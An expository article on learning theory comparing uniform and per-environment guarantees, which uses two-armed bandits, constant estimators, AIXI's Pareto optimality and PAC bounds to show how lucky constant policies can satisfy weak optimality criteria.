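# Uniform and per-environment guarantees, and the problem of lucky constant policies

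## What is a lucky constant policy, and what makes a guarantee uniform?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of procedures that improve with data. Its central results are guarantees, which are theorems that limit how much a procedure can lose while it learns which world it is in. A per-environment guarantee concerns one possible world at a time, while a uniform guarantee puts a single limit on the loss across a whole collection of possible worlds. A constant policy does the same thing whatever happens, so it never learns, but it is perfect in any world where that thing happens to be right. A guarantee about that world alone does not distinguish this lucky policy from an excellent learner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares a fixed bias to a stopped watch, which may show the right time when someone happens to look but cannot be relied on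 to tell the time.

### Agents, environments and regret

In each round, an agent chooses an action and receives an observation, a reward, or both. The *environment* is the rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what the agent has done so far. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the agent's next action from its history, meaning all the actions, observations and rewards so far. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses definitions of this kind, which are general enough to cover agents that might have to learn chess, drive a car or mow a lawn.

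A learning algorithm and a constant policy both take in a history and output an action. The learning algorithm may use averaging and model-fitting to choose its action, while the constant policy always outputs the same one. Both fit the definition of a policy, so a standard for good agents has to distinguish them by how well they perform.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it knows, or its designer assumes, that the environment belongs to some set, called the *environment class*. For example, the class might contain every environment in which each action has its own fixed chance of giving a reward or, far more broadly, every environment governed by a rule that a computer could follow. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) point out in *Bandit Algorithms* that a larger class means the learner knows less, and that little can be proved if the class is too general.

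Performance is measurable as *regret*. Write π for a policy, ν for an environment and n for the number of rounds. Then

Rₙ(π, ν) = expected reward of the best policy for ν − expected reward of π in ν,

with both rewards summed over the n rounds. The best policy for ν is the one that somebody who knew ν would choose, so regret is the price of not knowing. It is never negative. It also depends on the environment as much as on the policy, which means that a policy has a whole list of regrets, one for each environment in the class. Definitions of a good agent differ in how they turn that list into a verdict. One can look at a single entry, look at each entry separately, take the largest, or take an average weighted by a prior, that is, by how probable each environment seemed beforehand.

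### Two arms and a thousand rounds

The *two-armed bandit* is the smallest problem that shows the difficulty. The name goes back to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who studied how animals and people learn, had people play a machine with two levers that each paid out at random. In environment A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. In environment B, the probabilities are swapped. The class contains only these two environments, and the agent has 1,000 rounds.

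Every pull of the worse arm costs 0.2 on average, the gap between the two probabilities. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the general version of this, a lemma that underlies almost every proof in the field, and for two arms it reads

regret = gap × expected number of pulls of the worse arm.

Regret is therefore proportional to the number of bad pulls. The policy "always arm 1" makes no bad pulls in environment A and 1,000 in environment B, so its regret is 0 in A and 200 in B. Tossing a coin each round to choose the arm makes 500 bad pulls on average in either environment, for an average regret of 100.

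Now take a policy that tries each arm 50 times and then keeps whichever won more often, with a coin toss to settle ties. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this approach explore-first. The trial phase contains exactly 50 bad pulls. The remaining 900 rounds are all bad if the trial picked the wrong arm and all good otherwise, so everything hangs on how often the trial misleads. In environment A, arm 1 wins 30 of its 50 tries on average and arm 2 wins 20. Each count has variance 50 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12. The difference between the counts therefore has mean 10, variance 24 and standard deviation √24 ≈ 4.9. The trial misleads when this difference falls below zero, which is 10/4.9 ≈ 2.04 standard deviations under its mean, and a normal curve has about 2.1% of its area out there. Hence

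regret ≈ 0.2 × (50 + 900 × 0.021) ≈ 14.

By symmetry the figure is the same in environment B.

A proved upper bound on regret can be much larger than the actual regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári derive a bound for explore-first that comes to about 119 with these numbers, which is more than the regret of choosing by coin toss. The bound has to hold for a much wider range of reward distributions than wins and losses, which makes it looser in any particular case.

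Explore-first also wastes information here. The agent knows that the arms are either one way round or the other, so a win on arm 1 and a loss on arm 2 are equally strong evidence for environment A, and every round is equally informative whichever arm the agent pulls. A better policy keeps a running tally, moves it one step towards A or B after each round, and pulls the arm the tally favours, tossing a coin when it is level. The tally moves towards the true environment with probability 0.6. By a standard random-walk calculation, it spends an average of at most 10 rounds on the wrong side and 5 rounds level, however long the game lasts. Half of the level rounds are bad pulls, so the total expected regret is at most 0.2 × (10 + 2.5) = 2.5 in either environment.

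"Always arm 1" could have used the same evidence, but its record of wins has no effect on its next action. After 1,000 rounds in environment B it has won about 400 times, whereas it would have won about 600 in environment A, a difference of about 13 standard deviations. A *lucky constant policy* ignores evidence and does well only because its fixed behaviour suits the environment it is in, as "always arm 1" does in environment A. In environment B, the same policy has the worst possible regret.

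Any policy that learns must do slightly worse in environment A than the lucky constant policy, which always pulls arm 1. Zero regret in A requires pulling arm 1 in every round with certainty, whatever the rewards have been. But every sequence of wins and losses that can occur in A can also occur in B, so a policy that never leaves arm 1 in A never leaves it in B either, which makes it the constant policy. Judging policies by their regret in A alone therefore penalizes learning.

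### The delayed learner

Requiring success in both environments, at least in the long run, rules out the constant policy but still allows a similar policy, the *delayed learner*. It pulls arm 1 for N rounds regardless of what happens, and then starts the tally from zero. Its regret is at most 2.5 in environment A and at most 0.2N + 2.5 in environment B. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds n, so the delayed learner's average regret per round goes to zero in both environments as n increases, for every choice of N.

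If N is a million, the delayed learner loses 200,000 in reward in environment B before it begins to learn. Averaged over a billion rounds, this loss is 0.0002 per round. During the first million rounds it takes the same actions as "always arm 1" and gets rewards with the same probabilities, so no test of its behaviour in that period can tell the two apart. Somebody with access to its code could, but an observer with only the record would have to wait, without knowing for how long. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of very general learning agents, makes the same point about judging such agents after a fixed time, since the time they need depends on the environment.

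Philosophers of science have known a version of this problem for decades. Following Salmon, they complain that convergence to the truth in the long run is compatible with "any crazy behaviour in the short run". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a method can keep predicting that the next emerald will be blue after any number of green ones and still count as reliable, as long as it eventually settles on the right prediction. The entry also quotes William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to make the related point that an agent may never be certain that a method has settled on the right answer, even when it has.

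Some policies that most people would prefer also fail the long-run test. Explore-first with 50 tries per arm commits permanently to the wrong arm in about 2.1% of cases, so its average regret settles at about 0.004 per round and never reaches zero. Over a billion rounds it loses roughly four million, while the learner that slept through the first million rounds loses some 200,000. Over a thousand rounds in environment B, however, explore-first loses 14 and the other learner loses 200. The limit of average regret doesn't determine the regret at any particular n. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe an easy fix for explore-first's defect, a policy Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952 that follows the better-looking arm but returns to each arm at a sparse, endless schedule of fixed times.

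### Four statements and the order of their quantifiers

Most of the confusion in this area comes from sentences that differ only in word order. Here E is the environment class, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Four statements need separate names.

1. *Optimal here.* The policy π is optimal in this environment ν: Rₙ(π, ν) = 0.
2. *Solvable one at a time.* For each environment some policy is optimal: ∀ν ∈ E ∃π: Rₙ(π, ν) = 0.
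3. *Good eventually.* One policy does well in each environment in the long run, at no common rate: ∃π ∀ν ∈ E: Rₙ(π, ν)/n → 0 as n grows.
4. *Uniformly good.* One policy meets one bound in all of them: ∃π ∀ν ∈ E ∀n: Rₙ(π, ν) ≤ f(n), where f is a single function, chosen in advance for the whole class.

For the two-arm example, let the bound at 1,000 rounds be f(1,000) = 14.

| Policy | Regret in A, 1,000 rounds | Regret in B, 1,000 rounds | Good eventually? | Within 14 in both? |
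|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0 | 200 | no | no |
| Coin toss | 100 | 100 | no | no |
| 50 tries each, then commit | about 14 | about 14 | no | yes |
| Running tally | at most 2.5 | at most 2.5 | yes | yes |
| Delayed learner, N = 1,000 | 0 | 200 | yes | no |

The constant policy satisfies "optimal here" in environment A but not in B. The coin toss, explore-first and the tally are not optimal in either environment. The delayed learner is optimal in A until it starts learning. This is the opposite of what a test of learning should show, since in A every policy that responds to the evidence fails, and the only policy that passes pulls arm 1 in every round whatever happens.

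A class of environments is "solvable one at a time" if each environment has a policy that succeeds in it, even if no learner could find that policy. For example, "always arm 1" works in environment A and "always arm 2" works in B. Lattimore and Szepesvári state as a lemma that every bandit has a policy with zero regret, which is to always pull the best arm. This definition lets us choose the policy after we know the environment, but a real agent must start with its policy before it knows which environment it is in.

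With "good eventually" the order changes, and a single policy has to serve for the whole class. This is the point at which constant policies drop out. "Always arm 1" has an average regret of 0.2 in environment B for ever, and the coin toss has 0.1 in both. The delayed learner stays in, whatever the value of N. Lattimore and Szepesvári call vanishing average regret in every environment "a relatively weak objective". It is nonetheless the pattern behind several definitions for general agents. Lattimore and Hutter's *asymptotic optimality* requires one policy whose value approaches that of the best policy in every environment of the class, either outright or on average over time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on what one can prove about learning agents, calls a class learnable when one family of policies has regret that vanishes in each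 environment as the agent comes to care about an ever longer future. (Some classes fail even this, because they contain early mistakes that no later action can undo.)

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, gives a good reason to want at least this much. It proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal conditional on that fact. On this view, to say that an agent has learned which environment it is in is to make a claim about what it would do in both A and B. "Always arm 1" behaves well in A and badly in B, so it has learned nothing, even when it is in A and collects the maximum reward.

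The gap between "good eventually" and "uniformly good" becomes visible when one writes out the limit. Average regret vanishes in every environment if

∃π ∀ν ∈ E ∀ε > 0 ∃n₀ ∀n ≥ n₀: Rₙ(π, ν)/n ≤ ε.

In a per-environment guarantee, ∃n₀ comes after ∀ν, so the waiting time n₀ can depend on the environment ν and may vary without bound across the class. A uniform guarantee puts ∃n₀ before ∀ν, so one waiting time must work for every environment in the class.

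The number in the bound matters as well as the order of the symbols. If f(1,000) = 200, every policy in the example meets the bound, including one that pulls the worse arm every time. A policy whose actions do not depend on the rewards makes the same expected number of pulls of arm 1 in both environments, say k. Its regret is 0.2 × (1,000 − k) in A and 0.2 × k in B. These add up to 200, so at least one of them is 100 or more. A policy that meets a bound below 100 in both environments must therefore make some use of the rewards. A bound of 14 also limits how long the policy can wait before using them, because pulling arm 1 for the first 70 rounds already adds 14 to the regret in environment B.

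With only two environments in the class, a delayed learner does have a uniform bound, 0.2N + 2.5, but it is a very bad one, and fixing f beforehand excludes it. In an infinite class there may be no useful bound to fix. Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.6, while arm 2 pays nothing for its first k tries and 1 on every try after that, and the class contains one such environment for each positive integer k. A policy can try arm 2 at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and switch to it for good once it pays. This policy is eventually good in every environment, because arm 2 eventually starts paying and the policy loses nothing more after it switches.

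No policy is uniformly good in this class with a bound that grows more slowly than n, because for every n, every policy loses at least 0.075n in some environment. In an environment where k is larger than n, arm 2 never pays in time, so a policy that pulls it at least n/8 times on average loses at least 0.6 × n/8 = 0.075n. If the policy pulls arm 2 less often than that, then at least half the time it pulls it fewer than n/4 times. In the environment with k = n/4, arm 2 would have earned 0.75n in total against 0.6n for arm 1. The policy misses that gain of 0.15n at least half the time, so it again loses at least 0.075n on average.

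The same distinction appears in the theory of learning from examples, where a learner sees n labelled cases and has to classify new ones. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) call a rate *universal* when it holds for every source of data with constants that may depend on the source, and *uniform* when the constants are the same for all sources. If the learner assumes nothing about the correct classification rule, under mild conditions there is an algorithm whose error goes to zero for every source. But for any rate of decrease, however slow, some source keeps the algorithm's error above that rate for infinitely many n. Some problems have exponentially fast universal rates but no uniform rate.

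Bousquet and colleagues regard the universal notion as more realistic because, in practice, the data source stays fixed as the sample grows, whereas the uniform notion allows a new worst case at every sample size. Measured learning curves also often fall much faster than the uniform theory predicts. This argument is reasonable for someone who can keep collecting data and watch the curve. It is less helpful for judging whether a policy has started to learn by round 1,000, because the universal guarantee's unknown constant can be large enough to allow a delay of any length.

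*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) shows that one algorithm can sometimes have both a strong uniform guarantee and a strong guarantee on each fixed problem. The task is to predict a number about as well as the best of a given list of candidate predictors. For finite lists, an algorithm that blends the candidates instead of picking one attains both the best uniform rate and an exponential rate on each fixed problem. Picking the candidate that fits the data best attains only the exponential rate. For countably infinite lists, the paper proves that an algorithm can improve one guarantee only by giving up some of the other.

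## Which definitions of optimality does a lucky policy satisfy?

The policy "always arm 1" has zero regret in environment A, and both weak and strong definitions of optimality can mishandle this. The usual weak definition is *admissibility*, from statistics. Zero regret in one environment is enough to satisfy it, so the constant policy passes. *Instance optimality*, the usual strong definition, comes from computer science and requires a learner to come close to the best policy for each environment. The constant policy therefore sets a standard in A that no learner can meet.

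### Admissibility and the estimator that always outputs 7

One policy *dominates* another if its regret is no higher in any environment of the class and lower in at least one. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy dominates it. Researchers who study general agents usually call this property *Pareto optimality*, after the economic term for a situation in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

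In the two-armed bandit, the running tally dominates both the coin toss and explore-first, because its regret is lower in both environments. Nothing dominates "always arm 1", because no other policy has zero regret in environment A. So even with only two environments in the class, a policy that never learns is admissible, while explore-first, which learns, is not.

Statisticians usually meet the problem in estimation. An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample of data into a guess at an unknown number, such as the mean of the distribution that the data come from. The distribution corresponds to the environment, the estimator to the policy, and the error of the guess to regret. A university lecture, *Decision Theory 1* (2025), compares two estimators that see a single measurement x, judging them by expected squared error. Reporting x has an error of 1, whatever the true mean θ is. Always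 answering 3 has an error of (θ − 3)², which is below 1 when θ is between 2 and 4 and above 1 outside that range, so neither estimator dominates the other. More data would shrink the range in which the constant has the lower error, but never eliminate it. For example, the average of 100 such measurements has an error of 0.01, and the constant still has a lower error when θ is within 0.1 of 3.

To prove that a constant estimator is admissible, one has to rule out every competitor. Take the estimator that always outputs 7, and suppose another estimator is at least as good for every θ. When θ = 7, the constant has no error, so the competitor must have none either, which means it outputs 7 with certainty. If the measurements are normally distributed with mean θ, every sample that can occur when the mean is 8 or 80 can also occur when it is 7, so the competitor outputs 7 on those samples too.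 The competitor is therefore the same estimator and cannot be better for any θ.

The constant 7 is also admissible under a more forgiving standard, so the result doesn't depend on demanding perfection at a single point. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2023) allows any distribution with a finite mean and judges an estimator by the error that it stays within with probability 1 − δ. An estimator can then fail completely in, say, 5% of cases without being penalized. The constant is still admissible because a rare, enormous value can shift a mean without showing up in the data. For example, a source that produces 7 million once in a million draws and 0 otherwise has a mean of 7, but a sample of 1,000 draws from it is all zeros 99.9% of the time. Any estimator that matches the constant on this source has to answer 7 when it sees a thousand zeros. It must then also answer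 7 when the source produces only zeros, and be wrong by 7, as the constant is. By the same construction, an estimator that never does worse than the constant can't do better on any other distribution either, as long as δ is below one half. Dang and colleagues call admissibility "trivially weak" for this reason.

### Instance optimality and the hard-coded rival

An estimator is *instance-optimal* for a class of distributions if there is a constant κ such that, on every distribution in the class, its error is at most κ times that of any other estimator, including one designed for that particular distribution. This guarantee would be very attractive, because switching to another estimator could never reduce the error by more than a factor of κ.

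No estimator is instance-optimal, because it would have to compete with estimators that ignore the data. Dang and colleagues point out that for each distribution, some hard-coded estimator outputs the correct mean. Its error is zero, so κ times its error is also zero, however large κ is. An instance-optimal estimator would therefore have to be exact both when the mean is 7 and when the mean is 8, although the same sample can come from either distribution. The same problem arises in bandits. In each environment, some constant policy has zero regret, and an instance-optimal policy would have to match all of these policies.

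Adding a constant to the allowance changes the picture. Instance optimality began as a way to compare the running costs of algorithms, and Fagin, Lotem and Naor (2001), in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, define it with such a constant. Their algorithm B is instance-optimal if fixed numbers c and c′ exist such that

cost of B on input D ≤ c × (cost of A on input D) + c′

for every input D and every algorithm A in a stated class of competitors. If we put regret in place of cost and admit hard-coded policies as competitors, the first term on the right vanishes, because some competitor has zero regret in each environment. What remains is regret ≤ c′ in every environment, which is simply a uniform guarantee. The running tally meets it with c′ = 2.5. But no fixed c′ will do in the class where arm 2 starts paying only after k tries, because the worst-case regret there grows in proportion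 to n.

Computer scientists can usually require that every competing algorithm give the right answer on every input. This excludes an algorithm that prints one memorised answer, but it doesn't exclude luck. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list of a million in about 20 steps at worst. Another algorithm could look first at position 700,000 and fall back on binary search if the entry is not there. It is always correct, and on some inputs it finishes in one step. The same problem arises with the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would form around a set of n points. Finding it takes time proportional to n log n in the worst case, but for each set of points one can write an algorithm that takes time proportional to n on that set. *On Instance-Optimal Algorithms for a Generalization of Nuts and Bolts* (2022) quotes Afshani, Barbay and Chan on this point to explain why "tailor-made"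 competitors make too strong a benchmark.

Fagin and colleagues prove that lucky guesses can rule out instance optimality. In their problem, several lists rank the same objects, and the task is to find the object with the best combined grade. Suppose two lists rank 2n + 1 objects in opposite orders, and only the middle object has the top grade in both. An algorithm that reads down the lists needs at least n + 1 steps to reach that object, but one that happens to look it up first can confirm the answer with two look-ups. If the order is random, every algorithm needs at least n + 1 steps on average, although for each particular order some correct algorithm needs only two. So no algorithm is instance-optimal against all correct competitors. Fagin and colleagues therefore exclude algorithms that make "wild guesses", which are look-ups of objects the algorithm has not yet seen in a sorted list.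 Their Threshold Algorithm is instance-optimal against the remaining competitors.

Researchers still restrict the competing algorithms in this way. *Instance-Optimality of Single-Pair Personalized PageRank* (2026), which concerns a measure of how closely two points in a network are connected, counts an algorithm as a competitor only if it verifies its answer. Even with such restrictions, most problems have no instance-optimal algorithm. One exception is finding the shortest path between two points, which has an algorithm that is instance-optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

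A rule about verification is harder to apply to learning. A program can check a proposed shortest path, but no finite sample can verify that a mean is 7, as the source with the rare 7 million shows. A fair competition between learners requires deciding which other environments a competitor must also perform well in. Dang and colleagues do this with *neighbourhood optimality*, which compares estimators across sets of similar distributions.

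### Why AIXI is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality once looked like a substantial result for agents that act in very general environments. The best-known theoretical agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior that gives a positive weight to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is meant to define ideal behaviour for an agent that knows almost nothing about its surroundings.

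Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that no policy dominates AIXI. Write V(π, ν) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, and w(ν) for the prior weight of ν. A higher value in ν is the same thing as a lower regret there, so values can decide which policy dominates. The average value of a policy under the prior is

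W(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν in the class,

and the Bayesian policy is by definition one that makes W as large as possible. Now suppose that some policy σ dominated it. Then V(σ, ν) would be at least as high as the Bayesian policy's value in every environment and higher in at least one. Multiplying by the weights and adding up would give σ a higher W than the Bayesian policy, which already has the highest W there is. That is a contradiction, so σ does not exist.

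The proof needs every weight to be positive. If an environment had weight zero, σ could do better there without affecting W. The proof needs no other assumption about the environments, so the theorem holds for any finite or countable class. The theorem also shows that the running tally is admissible in the two-armed bandit, because the tally is the Bayesian policy for equal weights on A and B.

Statistics has a corresponding result. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), every Bayes estimator with finite average risk is admissible under standard regularity conditions, and every admissible estimator is a Bayes estimator for some prior, possibly one whose weights do not add up to a finite total. The constant 7, for example, is the Bayes estimator for somebody who is certain beforehand that the mean is 7. Hutter's proof likewise makes no use of learning. It shows only that AIXI is best by one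 particular average, and a policy that is best by some average can still be poor.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal among computable environments

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed that every other policy has this property too, because no policy dominates any other in the class of all computable environments. For any policy π and any challenger σ, they construct a "buddy" environment in which π does better than σ.

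Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the reward in round t is multiplied by a weight γₜ. The weights have a finite sum, so the total weighted reward is finite. Γₖ is the sum of the weights from round k onwards, which is the most weighted reward an agent can get from then on.

Suppose σ dominates π. Then σ earns more than π in some environment, so the two policies must at some point choose different actions while later rewards still have nonzero weight. Let h be the first history where their actions differ, and let k be the next round. Both policies can reach h because they agree on every action before it.

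In rounds 1 to k − 1, the buddy environment μ produces exactly the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does. From round k on, the reward is always 1 if the agent's action in round k is the one that π takes after h, and always 0 otherwise.

In μ, both policies go through h and collect the same rewards on the way. Then π takes the action that pays and σ takes one that does not, so

V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = Γₖ > 0.

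Hence σ is worse than π in μ. A program for μ has to store only the k − 1 observations and rewards in h and one action, so μ belongs to the class, and σ does not dominate π. This is true even if no program can compute π, since μ depends on only one of π's choices.

For example, let π be "always arm 1", and let σ pull arm 1 until it has lost three times in a row, and arm 2 from then on. In the buddy environment, the first three rounds pay nothing, so σ switches to arm 2 in round 4. Pulling arm 1 in round 4 leads to a reward of 1 in that round and every later one, while pulling arm 2 leads to no reward in any of them. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, π earns 0.9³/0.1 = 7.29 and σ earns 0, even though giving up on an arm after three losses is sensible in most bandits.

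This environment needs only six states: one for each of the first three rounds, one for the choice in round 4, one that always gives reward and one that never does. Leike and Hutter note that a finite-state environment of this sort is always enough for the proof, although the agent may not be able to observe the state. Restricting the class to finite-state environments therefore still leaves every policy Pareto optimal. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) extended the theorem to policies that choose actions at random.

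The same construction can also favour σ. Another buddy environment gives reward for ever if the agent switches to arm 2 after three losses, and σ gets more reward there. For each policy and each challenger, there is a buddy environment in which the policy gets more reward than the challenger, so even a policy designed to pull the worse arm whenever it can is Pareto optimal.

A larger class makes the condition easier to satisfy. With only A and B in the class, the running tally dominates the coin toss. This changes if we add a third environment in which the first pull always wins. From round 2 on, the agent always receives 1 if it pulled arm 1 in round 1 and pulls arm 2 in round 2, and always receives 0 otherwise. The coin toss makes those two pulls a quarter of the time. The tally never does, because a win on arm 1 makes it pull arm 1 again. So the tally no longer dominates the coin toss,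 although its behaviour in A and B has not changed. Among all computable environments, every policy is lucky somewhere, including policies that are not lucky in the original class.

Leike's thesis examines eight candidate definitions of optimality for general agents and finds some unattainable and others too easy to satisfy. Maximum reward in every round is impossible wherever no action earns it, and an agent can act optimally from the start only if it already knows the true environment. Every policy is Pareto optimal. Averages under a prior, such as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, depend on the prior, and a "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy unless that policy's expected future reward is very low. Leike finds only asymptotic optimality both attainable and demanding in this setting, but it does not limit how long an agent may delay learning.

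### What admissibility still excludes

Few people defend admissibility as a sufficient condition for optimality. Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, because if σ is never worse than π and sometimes better, there is no reason to choose π. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) concludes that a dominated procedure "should be eliminated from consideration" unless the better procedure requires too much computation.

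This criterion rules out no policies in the class of all computable environments, but it can be quite strict in narrower classes. For example, it rules out the delayed learner, which doesn't use the evidence from its first N rounds. A variant that makes the same N pulls but keeps a tally from round 1 does equally well through round N and better afterwards, in both A and B.

Admissibility also excludes some respectable statistical methods and allows some absurd ones. Suppose the task is to estimate d unknown means at once, from one measurement of each with variance 1. Reporting the measurements has a total expected squared error of d. *The Bayesian Way* explains that the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on the data, has a smaller total error for every possible set of means once d is more than 2. With ten means, the error falls from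 10 to 2 if all the true values are zero, and it stays slightly below 10 if they are far from zero. Reporting the measurements is therefore inadmissible. But an estimator that ignores the measurements and always answers zero is admissible, because nothing dominates it, even though its total error is 1,000 if each of the ten true means is 10.

A more recent example is estimating the hidden averages behind a set of counts when those averages cannot exceed a known whole number A. A standard method estimates the distribution of the averages from the counts. If every count equals x, its estimate is x. *Universal priors* (2026) proves that, if A is at least 3, no admissible estimator can do this for all three of the values A − 2, A − 1 and A, so some other estimator must dominate the standard one.

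An ordinary randomised trial is a clear example of a dominated policy in a bandit. An experimenter has K treatments and T participants, and must recommend one treatment at the end. The usual design gives each treatment to an equal number of people and ignores the results until everyone has been treated. *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (Imbens, Qin and Wager, 2025) compares this with designs that drop the worst-looking treatment part-way. With three treatments and 1,200 participants, one such design gives each treatment to 300 people, drops the worst-looking one, and divides the last 300 people equally between the other two. Each remaining treatment then has 450 participants instead of 400, which makes the comparison between them, the hardest one, more reliable.

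Imbens and colleagues measure a design by how fast the expected shortfall of the recommended treatment shrinks as the trial grows. Under equal allocation, it shrinks roughly like exp(−TΔ²/4Kσ²), where T is the sample size, K is the number of treatments, Δ is the gap between the two best treatments, and σ² is the variance of the outcomes. They prove that, with three or more treatments, suitable elimination schedules achieve a faster exponential rate in every environment of the class. The class contains all cases with a single best treatment and normally distributed outcomes of equal variance. The result applies to large trials and does not guarantee an improvement at every sample size. Successive rejects, an earlier elimination method, does worse than equal allocation when all the inferior treatments are equally good. With only two treatments, dropping one leaves nothing to compare, and equal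 allocation remains admissible by this measure when outcomes are success or failure.

Even in the class with three treatments, no design dominates the rule "always recommend treatment 1", which needs no trial. The rule has no shortfall when treatment 1 is best. To match the rule in that case, a design would have to recommend treatment 1 almost regardless of the data, so it would fail whenever another treatment is best.

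## How do PAC bounds rule out lucky policies?

The rule "always recommend treatment 1" is admissible because no other rule beats it where treatment 1 is best. Success in that case alone doesn't satisfy *probably approximately correct (PAC) learning*, which sets a small error limit ε and a sample size in advance. A single learner must meet them under every distribution in a class, including those where treatment 1 is the worst choice. The learner may exceed the error limit with a small probability δ, because any sample can be misleading.

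### One sample size for every distribution

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine could learn to recognise without being programmed with the rule. He defines a class of concepts as learnable if one algorithm works for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must find a program that never accepts a false case and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the true ones. It must run in time polynomial in h and the size of the problem.

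Later textbooks separate the two tolerances and often leave out the running time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of somebody who arrives on an island and has to learn from colour and softness which papayas are tasty. Let H be a set of candidate rules. H is PAC learnable if

A PAC bound requires a single learner to work for every true rule f in a class H and every distribution D over examples. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, there must be a sample size m(ε, δ), the same for every f and D, such that after at least that many independent examples, the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. A lucky policy that always outputs the same rule has no error when that rule is the true one, but it fails this requirement if H contains another rule that disagrees with it on some input, because D could put all its weight on that input.

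The definition fixes the learner and the function m before D and f are chosen. The sample size can therefore depend on the accuracy and confidence we want, but not on which papayas grow on the island or which ones are tasty. If D and f were chosen first, the definition would be worthless, because each island would have some hard-coded rule that satisfies it.

Suppose that H contains just two rules, "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty", and that the first is true on one island and the second on another. The constant predictor "tasty" has an error of 0 on the first island and 1 on the second, however many examples it sees, so no sample size m satisfies the PAC bound on both islands. A learner that tastes one papaya and gives its label to all the others has no error on either island, so m = 1 is enough for every ε and δ.

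With noisy data, the learner needs more examples. In the two-armed bandit, explore-first picks the wrong arm about 2.1% of the time after 50 tries of each arm, which satisfies δ = 5%. For δ = 1%, it needs about 65 tries of each. The policy "always arm 1" picks the wrong arm every time in environment B, no matter how long the trial is.

A delayed learner, which outputs a constant for its first N examples, is still a PAC learner if N is finite, but it has to add N to its sample size. A bound of m = 200 therefore rules out a learner with a delay of 200 examples.

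### Luck through selection

A policy can also look good because somebody chose it for its test results. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each of which fails in 5% of situations, and each takes 100 independent tests. A given candidate passes them all with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059, so we should expect about 6 perfect records. If the candidates' results are independent of one another, there is a 99.7% chance of at least one. A perfect record would be good evidence of a failure rate below 5% if the policy had been fixed before testing, but not if it was chosen for that record. With this many candidates, we should expect at least one to pass every test even if they all fail in 5% of situations.

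Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample misleading if some bad candidate looks perfect on it. To limit the probability of a misleading sample, take a candidate whose true failure rate is more than ε. It passes m independent tests with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

The *union bound* states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With |H| candidates, the probability that any bad one passes is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

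m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that comes to (ln 1000 + ln 20)/0.05 ≈ 198 tests. A single candidate fixed in advance would need 60. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 46 tests, so a million candidates need about 336. All the candidates can take the same tests, because the union bound doesn't require their results to be independent of one another.

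The calculation requires the list of candidates to be complete before anyone sees the tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that breaks this condition. It memorises the label of every papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for all others. If half the island's papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, this predictor makes no mistakes on the sample, but on new papayas it is a constant policy and is wrong half the time.

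Often no candidate is perfect, and the task is to choose the best of an imperfect lot. For this we need *uniform convergence*, which means that every candidate's failure rate on the tests is close to its true failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, combines with the union bound to give

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With the same 1,000 candidates, about 2,120 tests are enough to bring every measured rate within 5 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. The candidate with the best measured rate then has a true rate at most 10 points worse than the best candidate's. This takes more tests than before because the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. A single failure is enough to discard a candidate when we are looking for a perfect one, but comparing imperfect candidates requires estimating how often each fails.

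### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The formula is useless if H is infinite, but some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose a papaya is tasty whenever its softness is below some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but they give only 101 ways to label 100 papayas of different softness, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 74 for ε = δ = 0.05.

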